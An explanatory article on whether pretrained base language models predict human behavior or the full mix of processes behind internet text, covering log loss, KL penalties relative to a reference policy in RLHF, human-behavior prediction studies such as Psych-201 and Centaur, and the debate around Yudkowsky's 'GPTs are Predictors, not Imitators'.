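# Pretrained language models as models of internet text rather than of human behavior

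## What a base model predicts and how it serves as a reference for reinforcement learning

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet made into an assistant. In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Chatbots and reasoning models begin as base models, and developers turn them into products through further training, called post-training.

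Given the start of a text, a base model returns a probability for each token that could follow. Some researchers use these probabilities to forecast human behavior. If the model gives a reply a probability of 30 percent, they might infer that about 30 percent of people would answer that way. Others use the model as a reference in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn higher scores. They expect an optimized model that stays close to the reference to stay close to what people do. Whether either use is sound depends on what a base model is a model of. People wrote much of the text in a typical corpus, but templates, spam programs, machine translation, code generators and other language models produced some of it.

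### Next-token prediction and log loss

After the words "The food was", a model might put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" or "bland", to use an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020). A model that can predict one token can also give a probability to a whole text by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

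Training compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in the corpus. The log loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5, 4.61 for a token given probability 0.01, and zero for a token given probability 1. The training program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss.

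Suppose that the corpus contains many sentences beginning "We are sorry for the delay and will send you a", and that the next word is "refund" in 70 percent of them and "replacement" in 30 percent. A model that splits its probability evenly has an average loss of 0.69 per prediction. A model that puts 90 percent on "refund" does worse, at 0.76, because it incurs a large loss in the 30 percent of cases where the next word is "replacement". Predicting exactly 70 and 30 gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.61. In general, the best solution to the training objective is the true distribution of the corpus. *A Mathematical Exploration* adds that no real model reaches this solution, because data, optimization and the network's capacity are all limited.

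The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the sentences. If a shop's software produced half of them by filling in a template, those count as much as the ones an employee typed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes pretraining as learning the distribution of language in a large text corpus, and notes that base models may reproduce the factual errors such corpora contain. A model lowers its log loss by assigning high probability to sentences that are common in the corpus, even if they are false.

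### KL divergence and nats

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

KL(P || Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a customer complains of a late parcel. The reference model asks for the order number 99 percent of the time and offers an immediate refund 1 percent of the time, while an optimized model does each half the time. The divergence of the optimized model from the reference is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. It comes mainly from the refund, which the optimized model has made fifty times as likely. If the optimized model offered the refund every time, the divergence would be ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats. At 10 nats, a model could always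 give a response that the reference gives about once in 22,000 times.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Putting the reference first gives 0.64 nats instead of 1.61 for the same pair of models. In pretraining, the corpus comes first. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states that a language model's loss equals the entropy of the data plus KL(data || model), and *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves this for next-token prediction. Training can't change the entropy, which is a property of the text (0.61 in the refund example), so lowering the loss is the same as lowering this divergence. In reinforcement learning, the optimized model comes first instead. From here on, "KL divergence" means KL(optimized model || reference policy) unless noted otherwise, where the reference policy is the model that the optimized one must stay close to.

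### The penalty and what designers wanted from it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. The usual objective is to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(optimized model || reference policy)

where the coefficient β sets the price of departure. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward usually arrives once, at the end of a completed answer, while the program charges the penalty token by token, as β times the difference between the two models' log probabilities for the token just produced. Those charges add up over an answer or a longer episode, and the total that a model may spend is its KL budget.

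In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied this penalty, which earlier work had used on sequence and dialogue models, to a large pretrained language model, GPT-2. They wrote that the penalty encourages variety and keeps the model's text close to the kind people had judged, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. The penalty was also part of the task when the model had to continue a story in a cheerful or vivid style, because the human judges rated only style and the researchers relied on the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic. Runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence, which in one set of runs was 8 nats for 24-token continuations. Larger divergences led to higher reward but less natural text.

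Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed why something like the penalty is necessary even with a flawless reward. Without it, the best policy is to produce only the highest-scoring text, or to choose among a few that tie for the highest score. For example, a model trained to write poems would write the same poem every time, even if the reward measured quality perfectly. With the penalty, the optimal probability of each text is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

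Suppose that in the customer-service case the refund earns a reward of 1 and the request for an order number earns 0. The optimal share of refunds then rises from 1 percent in the reference to 2.7 percent at β = 1, 60 percent at β = 0.2, and 99.6 percent at β = 0.1. So β and the scale of the rewards largely determine how strongly the reference restrains the optimized model. Under the same formula, two replies that earn the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference. If the reference gives a stock phrase from a template five times the probability of a sentence a person would type, and the reward model scores them equally, the optimized model keeps the five-to-one ratio.

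Another motive for the penalty was stability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, lists what happens when optimization goes wrong: repeated text, sudden switches of language, floods of special characters, and plausible mathematical reasoning that ends in wildly wrong answers. A penalty for diverging from the reference discourages such output, because the reference gives it little probability. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert says that practitioners watch the KL divergence during training and usually take a very large value as a sign of a bug or a broken model, although some recent recipes drop the KL term.

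The most ambitious motive for the KL penalty is to keep a model from doing what people wouldn't do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which reports a KL-limited model that learned to fall silent, expresses this hope in its title. If people would almost never do some terrible thing, and the reference policy imitates people, then doing it should incur a heavy penalty, because KL(optimized || reference) grows large when the optimized model makes likely what the reference had made very unlikely.

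But the reference only imitates the trusted people, and a model can be close to the reference without being close to them. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-outcome case in which the trusted person never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it with a 1 percent chance. The imitator is excellent by log loss, only 0.01 nats from the person. An optimized model identical to the imitator has zero divergence from its reference but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does. Whether taking the action 1 percent of the time is harmful depends on the action, but the penalty is zero either way.

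### Which model is the reference

The reference policy is often a model that has been trained further, rather than the raw base model. According to Lambert's textbook, it is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already been trained on examples of good answers, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes the reference as often the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, another name for instruction tuning. Even Ziegler and colleagues modified GPT-2 slightly before using it as the reference. For the style tasks, they first trained it further on a collection of books, and for all tasks they sharpened its probabilities, making unlikely tokens even less likely.

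Claims about what the corpus contains and what log loss rewards are therefore about base models, while claims about the penalty are about whichever checkpoint the developers chose as the reference. Claims about base models are also relevant to a fine-tuned checkpoint, because it starts from the base model's probabilities and supervised fine-tuning minimizes the same loss on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of texts. A checkpoint that has been through reinforcement learning is further from the base model. Kalai and colleagues point to published results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's probabilities matched its rate of correct answers well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

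### From behavior to probability

Suppose a customer contacts an online shop about a parcel that hasn't arrived, and an agent deals with it. For the agent's actions to be reflected in a base model's probabilities, they have to be written down, published, crawled and filtered, and then the model has to learn them. Each step changes how the agent's behavior is represented.

Much of what a customer service agent does appears in the chat transcript as a pause at most. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied about 2.56 million after-sales chats on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao during four weeks of early 2024. Agents handled between two and three chats at a time, and during a chat lasting under eight minutes they spent about three minutes attending to other customers. They also had to contact sellers or internal systems to get approval for a solution.

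The agent also may not have written the words that do appear. On Taobao, a chatbot answers first. If it fails, a human agent takes over and can search a library of ready-made replies. During the experiment, Alibaba also gave about half of the 5,940 agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution. Those agents used its drafts in 21.5 percent of their chats, and they sent them unchanged more often than they edited them. Choosing to send a draft is a kind of human behavior, but a language model wrote the draft.

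Somebody also has to publish the exchange, and most exchanges are never published. *Towards Automated Customer Support* (2018) reported that companies kept support conversations on closed systems to protect customers' privacy and company know-how, and that the notable exception was a collection of public exchanges on Twitter. Access is still limited. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a dataset of calls to health insurers, contains 50 real transcripts, each reviewed by a partner health system before release, and 1,000 synthetic calls.

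Simulated service dialogues appear to be shorter and tidier than real ones. *NatCS* (Gung, Moeng and colleagues, 2023) compared private transcripts from five call centers with four public datasets of written, simulated service dialogues. The real calls averaged over 70 turns, against 14 to 22 in the public datasets. They were also harder for a small base model to predict. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, was 22.4 on the real calls and 10 to 17 on the public datasets. Some of that gap may come from the messiness of transcribed speech, and the model was tiny by present standards, so the figures are little guide to how well a large model would predict either kind of dialogue.

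Most of what the public web holds about late parcels is text around the exchange, such as complaints, help pages and company announcements. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or substantially altered about 18 percent of the text in consumer complaints to a US financial regulator, and up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases. These are statistical estimates over whole collections, and they cannot distinguish a complaint that a model invented from one that it polished.

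A crawler collects the pages it can reach, which excludes anything behind a login. Developers then filter these pages, which can bring the corpus closer to human behavior or take it further away. Removing duplicates cuts down on repeated text, such as the same apology on ten thousand shop pages, but a filter that favors clean prose may discard the misspelled, halting exchanges that are closest to how people talk. Developers often add synthetic data at this stage, then train the base model on the resulting corpus.

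### Composition mismatch and prediction error

A model's predictions can differ from human behavior because of two separate gaps, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose that human agents ask for the order number 80 percent of the time when a customer reports a late parcel. In the corpus, that request follows a message like the customer's only 50 percent of the time, because so much of the surviving text is complaints and tidy sample dialogues. The trained model gives the request a probability of 55 percent. The 30-point gap between how people behave and what the corpus contains is called composition mismatch. Prediction error is the 5-point gap between what the corpus contains and the probabilities the model has learned.

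In this example, prediction error happens to move the model closer to the real agents, but it could as easily have moved it further away. Someone who only compared the model with real agents would see a gap of 25 points and wouldn't know which part of the process to repair. More text of the same kind or a larger network can reduce prediction error but not composition mismatch, which a model that predicted the text perfectly would reproduce in full.

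Composition mismatch would exist even if people had written every word. Writers leave out what everyone knows and dwell on what is odd, a tendency known as reporting bias. For example, a customer whose refund arrives on time has little reason to post about it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes that, as a result, likely events are underrepresented in text and unlikely ones are overrepresented. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites a standard example from Gordon and Van Durme, that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

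Both gaps appear in a study of color. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared language models' judgments of the typical colors of objects with people's judgments and with the colors that text mentions. The models matched the text more closely than they matched the people, as one would expect of accurate models of a skewed corpus. On average they also exaggerated the skew, by about 5 percent for objects of a single color, which looks like additional prediction error. A follow-up, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), found that the largest models of the time, such as PaLM with 540 billion parameters, had begun to overcome the bias. These models may still have been following their corpus, because a direct question about the color of a banana is a different context from a passing mention of one, and the text that follows such questions may well be accurate.

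Prediction error is hard to measure directly because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by using an artificial language. They trained one model on 1.5 million sentences from the web, treated its output as the language, and trained other models on a million samples of it. This let them compare each learned probability with the true one. The new models gave too little probability to sentences they hadn't seen from the language, especially rare ones, and too much to garbled sentences. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

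Those models were small, but Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models of up to 72 billion parameters by having them continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. As a continuation gets longer, the model's uncertainty at each step rises above its log loss on human text, which suggests that small errors compound when the model reads its own output. In larger models this gap was moderately smaller for code but hardly smaller for prose. At the rate of improvement the researchers consider typical, reducing the gap tenfold for prose would take ten billion times as much data.

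## The view that base models are models of people

A base model can have both of these gaps and still be mostly a model of people. The argument for this view is that most of the text that survives filtering began with a person, including some that a machine finished. For example, someone composed the apology that a shop's software now sends to every customer, and someone wrote the novel that a program translated. The share of a corpus that no person wrote has to be measured, but if most of the text comes from people, a model can't predict it well without predicting them.

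The next step in the argument is that log loss rewards a model for inferring what the writer knows, wants and gets wrong. Suppose a web page shows the homework of a pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms. The pupil has written "1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5" and "1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7", and the next line begins "1/4 + 1/5 =". A model that predicted only correct arithmetic would put nearly all its probability on 9/20. If it left 1 percent for 2/9, and the pupil wrote 2/9, its loss would be 4.61 nats. A model that had inferred the pupil's mistake and put 80 percent on 2/9 would have a loss of 0.22 nats. Similarly, if a customer complaining about a parcel mentions a birthday on Saturday, the customer probably wants the parcel more than a refund, and a model that infers this will predict the rest of the complaint better. Nobody labels the pupil's misunderstanding or the customer's wish in the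 training data, but both affect which words come next.

Rotem Monsa, a researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a similar argument about personality. According to Feng Weiwei's *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应* ("AI can test personality and predict human reactions", 2026), Monsa reasons that personality shows in language, so models may learn its structure as a by-product of training. Monsa's team had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual and the other on an astrology textbook, and gave them to 600 people. GPT-4 predicted the average answers accurately before seeing any of them. Monsa expects weaker results in other languages and cultures because the training text is mainly English and Western. GPT-4 is a post-trained model, so its success is only indirect evidence about base models.

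If the argument is right, base models should be good at predicting what people do in experiments, and should get better at it as they get better at predicting text. Post-training should make these predictions somewhat less accurate, because it rewards helpful or correct answers whether or not people would give them.

### Predicting people in psychology experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested these expectations on Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. The experiments covered topics such as gambling, memory, moral dilemmas and word recognition. Researchers contributed the data after a public call on social media. Each record is a plain-language transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response.

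In one of these transcripts, the participant has to press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it doesn't. The participant correctly rejects "bunkpunk", mistakenly rejects "seaplane" and then accepts "bloodshed". A model that predicts this person well has to assign some probability to the mistake.

The measure is the negative log-likelihood of each response, summed over its tokens. This is the same log loss that pretraining minimizes, but computed only on the participant's responses instead of the whole transcript. The base model Qwen2.5-72B did best overall, with an average loss of 1.557 nats, equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of about 21 percent. That figure is hard to judge by itself because some experiments offer two keys to press and others ask for any word that comes to mind.

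The study's main results are therefore comparisons between models. Binz and colleagues compared base models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, each with its own post-trained versions. They reported the difference as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores. Post-training made predictions worse by an average of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models, which developers train to work step by step toward correct answers, and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. By the usual conventions, these effects are very small. If the losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would put the post-trained model's average loss above about 54 percent of the base model's losses, instead of 50 percent. But the base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison.

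In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that a model's top choice matched people's responses less often after post-training. Greater decisiveness therefore can't fully explain why post-trained models have higher log loss. It would raise log loss because people vary, but the top choice would still match people's responses at least as often as before. Formatting doesn't explain the result either. The main comparison used plain transcripts, and post-trained models predicted even worse when given the transcripts in the chat format they normally receive.

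In the Qwen family, newer base models predicted people better than older ones, as the view implies. Instruction tuning also worsened predictions more in newer models, by 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Across all three families, the decline was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

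Descriptions of the participants made almost no difference. The researchers put a short mock interview before each transcript, giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. This may still be compatible with the view that these models infer a great deal about whoever is writing, because each transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, and a model may infer more from fifty of someone's choices than from their age.

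These results are good evidence that pretraining teaches a model something about human behavior and that current post-training removes some of it. They are much weaker evidence that a base model is a model of people in general, because every transcript begins with instructions to a human participant, and the model only has to predict what that person did next. A base model could do this very well and still give a lot of probability to spam, boilerplate or a program's output after the opening words of a web page about late parcels. Two base models with identical scores on Psych-201 could differ widely in how much probability they give to such text.

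### What training on human choices adds

Binz and colleagues also tested whether post-training necessarily makes models less human-like, using Centaur, a language model that an overlapping team had trained further on people's recorded choices. On experiments unlike any in its training data, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its base model, by an average d of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), which introduced Centaur, had reported that the model also generalized to new participants, new cover stories for familiar tasks, and new domains.

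Centaur's gain partly supports the view. A fairly small amount of training on human choices carried over to unfamiliar tasks, which would be surprising if the base model had learned little about people. But the gain also shows that the base model's probabilities did not already match people's, even in transcripts made for predicting human choices, with those choices clearly marked.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) measured how much training on human choices improves base models' predictions of people. It applied Centaur's recipe to fourteen base models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. The training data was Psych-101, the forerunner of Psych-201, with 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. The smallest Qwen3 model's loss on new participants in familiar experiments fell from 0.731 to 0.528 nats, which raises the typical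 probability of the actual choice from 48 to 59 percent. Larger base models gained less because they predicted people better to begin with. The largest Qwen3 model's loss fell by 0.138 nats, compared with 0.203 for the smallest.

Training helped less reliably on eighteen unfamiliar experiments. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one, Qwen3-14B, on the familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the unfamiliar ones. This suggests that much of what a small model learns from human choices is specific to the kinds of experiment it has seen, and that general knowledge of people comes largely from pretraining at scale. It doesn't contradict Centaur's result, which came from a model with 70 billion parameters, because most of the trained models were smaller than Qwen3-14B.

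Critics of Centaur had suspected that it only continues patterns in a participant's past choices and ignores the task. To test this, Oh and Gobet replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with placeholders but kept the choices. Their models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so past choices alone can't explain the models' accuracy.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues obtained a similar benefit outside the psychology laboratory. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, they trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 social science experiments. They report that their best model came 36 percent closer to the distribution of people's answers in studies it had not been trained on.

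### Games and gambles

Base models did better in every domain of Psych-201, but only in some domains of another large comparison. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained counterparts on 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds. The players split a sum of money, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller's recommendation, or played repeated games of cooperation. Their opponents were language models or strategies taken from one. The base model's predictions correlated better with the people's decisions in 213 of the 235 comparisons that passed the researchers' filters.

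Post-trained models predicted people's choices better than base models by about four to one in one-round games and about two to one in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls predictions toward what people ought to do. This makes predictions more accurate when people roughly do what textbook theory prescribes, as they often do in a simple game played once, but less accurate when they retaliate, bluff or return favors.

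The two studies seem to disagree about gambles, which Psych-201 also includes, and part of the reason may be that they measure accuracy differently. Suppose 70 percent of people accept one gamble and 30 percent accept another, while a post-trained model predicts 99 percent and 1 percent. The model's predictions correlate perfectly with people's acceptance rates, but its average log loss is 1.39 nats, twice what it would get by guessing 50 percent both times. Shapira and colleagues used correlation and presented each lottery by itself, whereas Binz and colleagues used log loss and included the participant's earlier choices. Log loss is the more relevant measure for someone who wants to read a model's 30 percent as 30 percent of people.

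The study of games also shows how much the prompt's format matters. The study rescales the probabilities that a model gives to the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject", so that they add up to one, and ignores any probability given to other text. The researchers discarded any pair in which either model put less than 80 percent of its probability on permitted answers. When they replaced the rigid formatting with ordinary language, the base models put so little probability on the permitted answers that the comparison became impossible. The models may have contained just as much information about bargaining as before, but the looser prompt led them to predict some other kind of text.

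*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) objects more directly to the idea that language models have learned how people behave. The study asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems involving two gambles, for example a certain $5 against an even chance of $10. The textbook strategy is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that strategy. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the strategy and 0.61 with what people chose. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, it made less rational predictions, which were closer to what people chose.

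Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were not especially rational, but they were still mediocre predictors. The best, GPT-4-Turbo, reached a correlation of 0.60 with people's choices, and in some cases its answers seemed not to depend on the stated probabilities at all.

Liu and colleagues tested only post-trained models (two versions each of GPT-4 and Llama 3, and Claude 3 Opus), so a defender of the view could blame post-training for the results. But Shapira and colleagues found that base models did worse than post-trained ones at ranking lotteries, so using a base model might not help. Liu and colleagues also suggest that editing removes mistakes and bad reasoning from blog posts, news articles and books, which makes people look more careful in the corpus than they are. This would affect base models too and, like reporting bias, would be a form of composition mismatch.

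Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They showed models the choices someone had made among bundles of sweets, asked how strongly each choice suggested a liking for a particular sweet, and compared the answers with those people had given in an earlier psychology experiment. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97. People tend to interpret others' choices as if those choices were rational, even though their own often aren't, and the model did the same. Text is full of people explaining what others did and why, so a model that learned from it could be accurate about how people describe one another but inaccurate about what they do.

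### Averages and individuals

The most impressive forecasts of human behavior by language models have been of averages. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), published in Nature, covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would respond to each version of a survey. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects.

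Memorization alone can't explain GPT-4's accuracy, because the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the time its training data ended. GPT-4 was less accurate on a second collection of 606 effects from very large studies, but its accuracy there was also comparable to that of experts' pooled predictions.

GPT-4 was much better at ranking the effects than at estimating their size. Its estimates were around twice as large as the real effects, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study. This error may not matter to a pollster choosing between two messages, but it will mislead anyone who treats the model's probabilities as shares of a population. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found a related distortion in simulated survey respondents,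 which tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

Predicting particular people is harder still. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which "digital twins", models set up to stand in for specific people, failed to reproduce those people's views.

GPT-4 is post-trained, and Shapira and colleagues note that nearly all research using language models as stand-ins for people relies on post-trained models. Post-training narrows the range of a model's answers, so some of the exaggeration may come from it rather than from pretraining. But GPT-4 probably learned most of what it knows about how Americans respond to a message in pretraining, so its success with averages gives the view some support.

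### Acting like a person for a whole session

In Psych-201, a model predicts each response after reading what the person did up to that point. If it gets one wrong, it still sees the person's actual response before predicting the next. A model that acts for itself gets no such correction, because it continues from its own earlier choices. Cao and colleagues found that small errors in text seem to compound this way, and errors in behavior could too.

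In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five models, each of which played 50 full sessions of a game. The player picks one of six potions to brew and then guesses its recipe. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and some recipes help with others. The player makes 144 choices, without being told which potion to pursue, and then takes a surprise test on all the recipes.

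People spread their attention over nearly all the potions. They guessed the recipe correctly 40 percent of the time while learning and 64 percent of the time in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the learning phase but worse in the test, because they tended to find one recipe that worked and make it repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people on several measures, though its sessions were less varied than theirs. Telling Gemini and GPT-5 to behave like the student participants helped little.

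Those four models are all post-trained assistants or reasoning models, and the evidence from Psych-201 suggests they would be less human-like than their base models. The fifth, Centaur, had extra training meant to make it more human-like, but it also fitted people poorly. It picked the easier potions about as often as people did on average, but it learned fewer recipes and switched potions more than people did, while most of the other models switched less. Every model's sessions, including Centaur's, were further from the nearest human's than people's sessions were from one another.

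Molinaro and colleagues didn't test an untouched base model, so their study can't show how one would have played. Centaur's failure does show that a model can predict people's choices well one at a time without producing a human-like session of its own. This matters for reinforcement learning, where the optimized model also generates its own history and the reference policy scores each token given that history. After enough unusual steps, the reference policy is predicting the continuation of a history that no person produced.

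Centaur also had trouble keeping to the role of a participant. When the researchers sampled from its probabilities without sharpening them, it often produced something that wasn't one of the available options, and they had to run the same prompt several times to get a valid choice.

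## The view that base models are models of everything that produces text

On a second view of base models, pretraining teaches a model about whatever affects the text in its corpus, and people are one part of that. Even when a person types every word of a text, the words may depend on things that the person neither chose nor understood. When a depot worker types "delayed in Leipzig, snow" on a parcel's tracking page, the worker is reporting the weather, so a model that had learned all about depot workers but nothing about the weather would be bad at predicting "snow". The tracking system then adds a date, a time and a reference number that nobody typed.

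### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, made an influential argument for this view in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023). He was responding to people who thought a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the people who wrote it. By "GPTs" he meant models trained to predict the next token.

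One of his examples is a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, as in "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but the model sees 8633 first and has to find the factors. If it can find them, its loss on 89 is close to zero, compared with 3.22 nats if it spreads its probability evenly over the 25 primes below 100. When the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them instantly. Nobody has publicly shown how to recover them from the product in a reasonable time, but a model that could do so would still get a lower loss.

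Hash functions create the same asymmetry. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, and it is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Anyone can take some texts, compute their hashes, and make a page that lists each hash followed by its text. A model that reads the page from left to right gets each hash first and would have to reverse the function to predict the text.

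These lists are rare, but a lot of ordinary text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how the experiment turned out, and a news story depends on what happened that day. A model has to predict these outcomes, which the scientist and the reporter only had to write down. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the general principle that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causes behind it.

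The argument also applies to text that contains mistakes. The pupil who wrote 2/9 was following a bad rule for adding fractions, but a model has to be able to predict both that mistake and the 9/20 written by a pupil who adds correctly. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their mistakes on stage without being equally prone to them. In his most extreme example, a person makes up a string of nonsense words, and an imagined mind that has read the person's whole social media history gives the next word a probability of 20 percent. Inventing the word took no particular ability, but predicting it would take extraordinary ability.

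Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is not capped at human ability, because a model that already matched the best human writer could still lower its loss by predicting better. He also concludes that a model that does the task well need not think like a person, because the task differs from that of being a person. He adds that it would be surprising if it did. He does not claim that any particular model will surpass people. He wrote that GPT-4 was still less smart than a human in many ways, and that GPTs obviously wouldn't learn to factor large numbers.

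A reviewer on the forum LessWrong later objected that the title of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is about what the models are, while the argument is only about what developers train them to do. The objection is fair, because a network could learn a prediction task largely by imitating.

Another commenter, titotal, argued that a model trained only on chess games between humans, however good it became, would be predicting the moves of someone like Magnus Carlsen, and that a chess engine built to win would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that this depends on the order of information in the text. If each record names the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play better than any human when the prompt begins by announcing a win for White. Titotal answered that this would still be pattern matching on human games, and much less efficient than training a system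 to win.

Both are partly right. A person chose every move in the chess records, so predicting the records well mostly means predicting people well. In the list of hashes, the only human choice that helps with prediction is the choice of what text to hash. How far Yudkowsky's argument applies to a piece of text therefore depends on what determined its next word.

### What a model with limited resources would learn

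In the main reply in the comments, Jan Kulveit agreed that the task doesn't limit a model to human-level ability. But he denied that we can learn much from this about how a real model will think, because both brains and language models have limited resources and must use them where they reduce prediction error the most.

This changes the conclusion about mistakes. Kulveit distinguishes systematic errors from random ones. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to emulate the process that led to it, such as predicting the pupil's 2/9 by adding the numerators and the denominators, as the pupil did. Predicting a random slip or an invented word is more like predicting lottery numbers, and a model with limited resources would devote little capacity to it. So a real model might do a good deal of human-like processing because it takes less computation, even though an ideal predictor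 would not need it. Kulveit also allows that a model could predict what people write in a very non-human way.

He also rejected the claim that the models' task is harder than being human. Brains also try to predict what their senses will report, and doing that perfectly would also require understanding everything in the observable universe. One of his friends, for example, had to predict the combined results of huge numbers of particle collisions to help detect the Higgs boson. Scott Alexander makes a related argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, which says that people are predictors of sense data at the same level at which AIs are next-token predictors.

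Yudkowsky answered that he had meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve the models' task, so nobody should expect training to stop producing improvements at that point. He hadn't meant to compare the two tasks in the abstract. Kulveit agreed with Yudkowsky's point but maintained that the post's step from a harder and different task to a different way of thinking was invalid.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, responded on the Effective Altruism Forum that he agreed GPTs are best thought of as predictors and expected them to think in ways very unlike humans. But he doubted that we can learn much about a model that is nowhere near perfect from how hard it would be to do its task perfectly. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly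 would require breaking the encryption, which in some sense is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the time is easy. Similarly, a base model can get a low average loss while treating every hash as noise.

Christiano thought the important question was whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. For example, one could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or have it predict the words of someone reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying the steps people take, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. He expected the balance between the two kinds of thinking to remain an empirical question until well after AI had become transformative.

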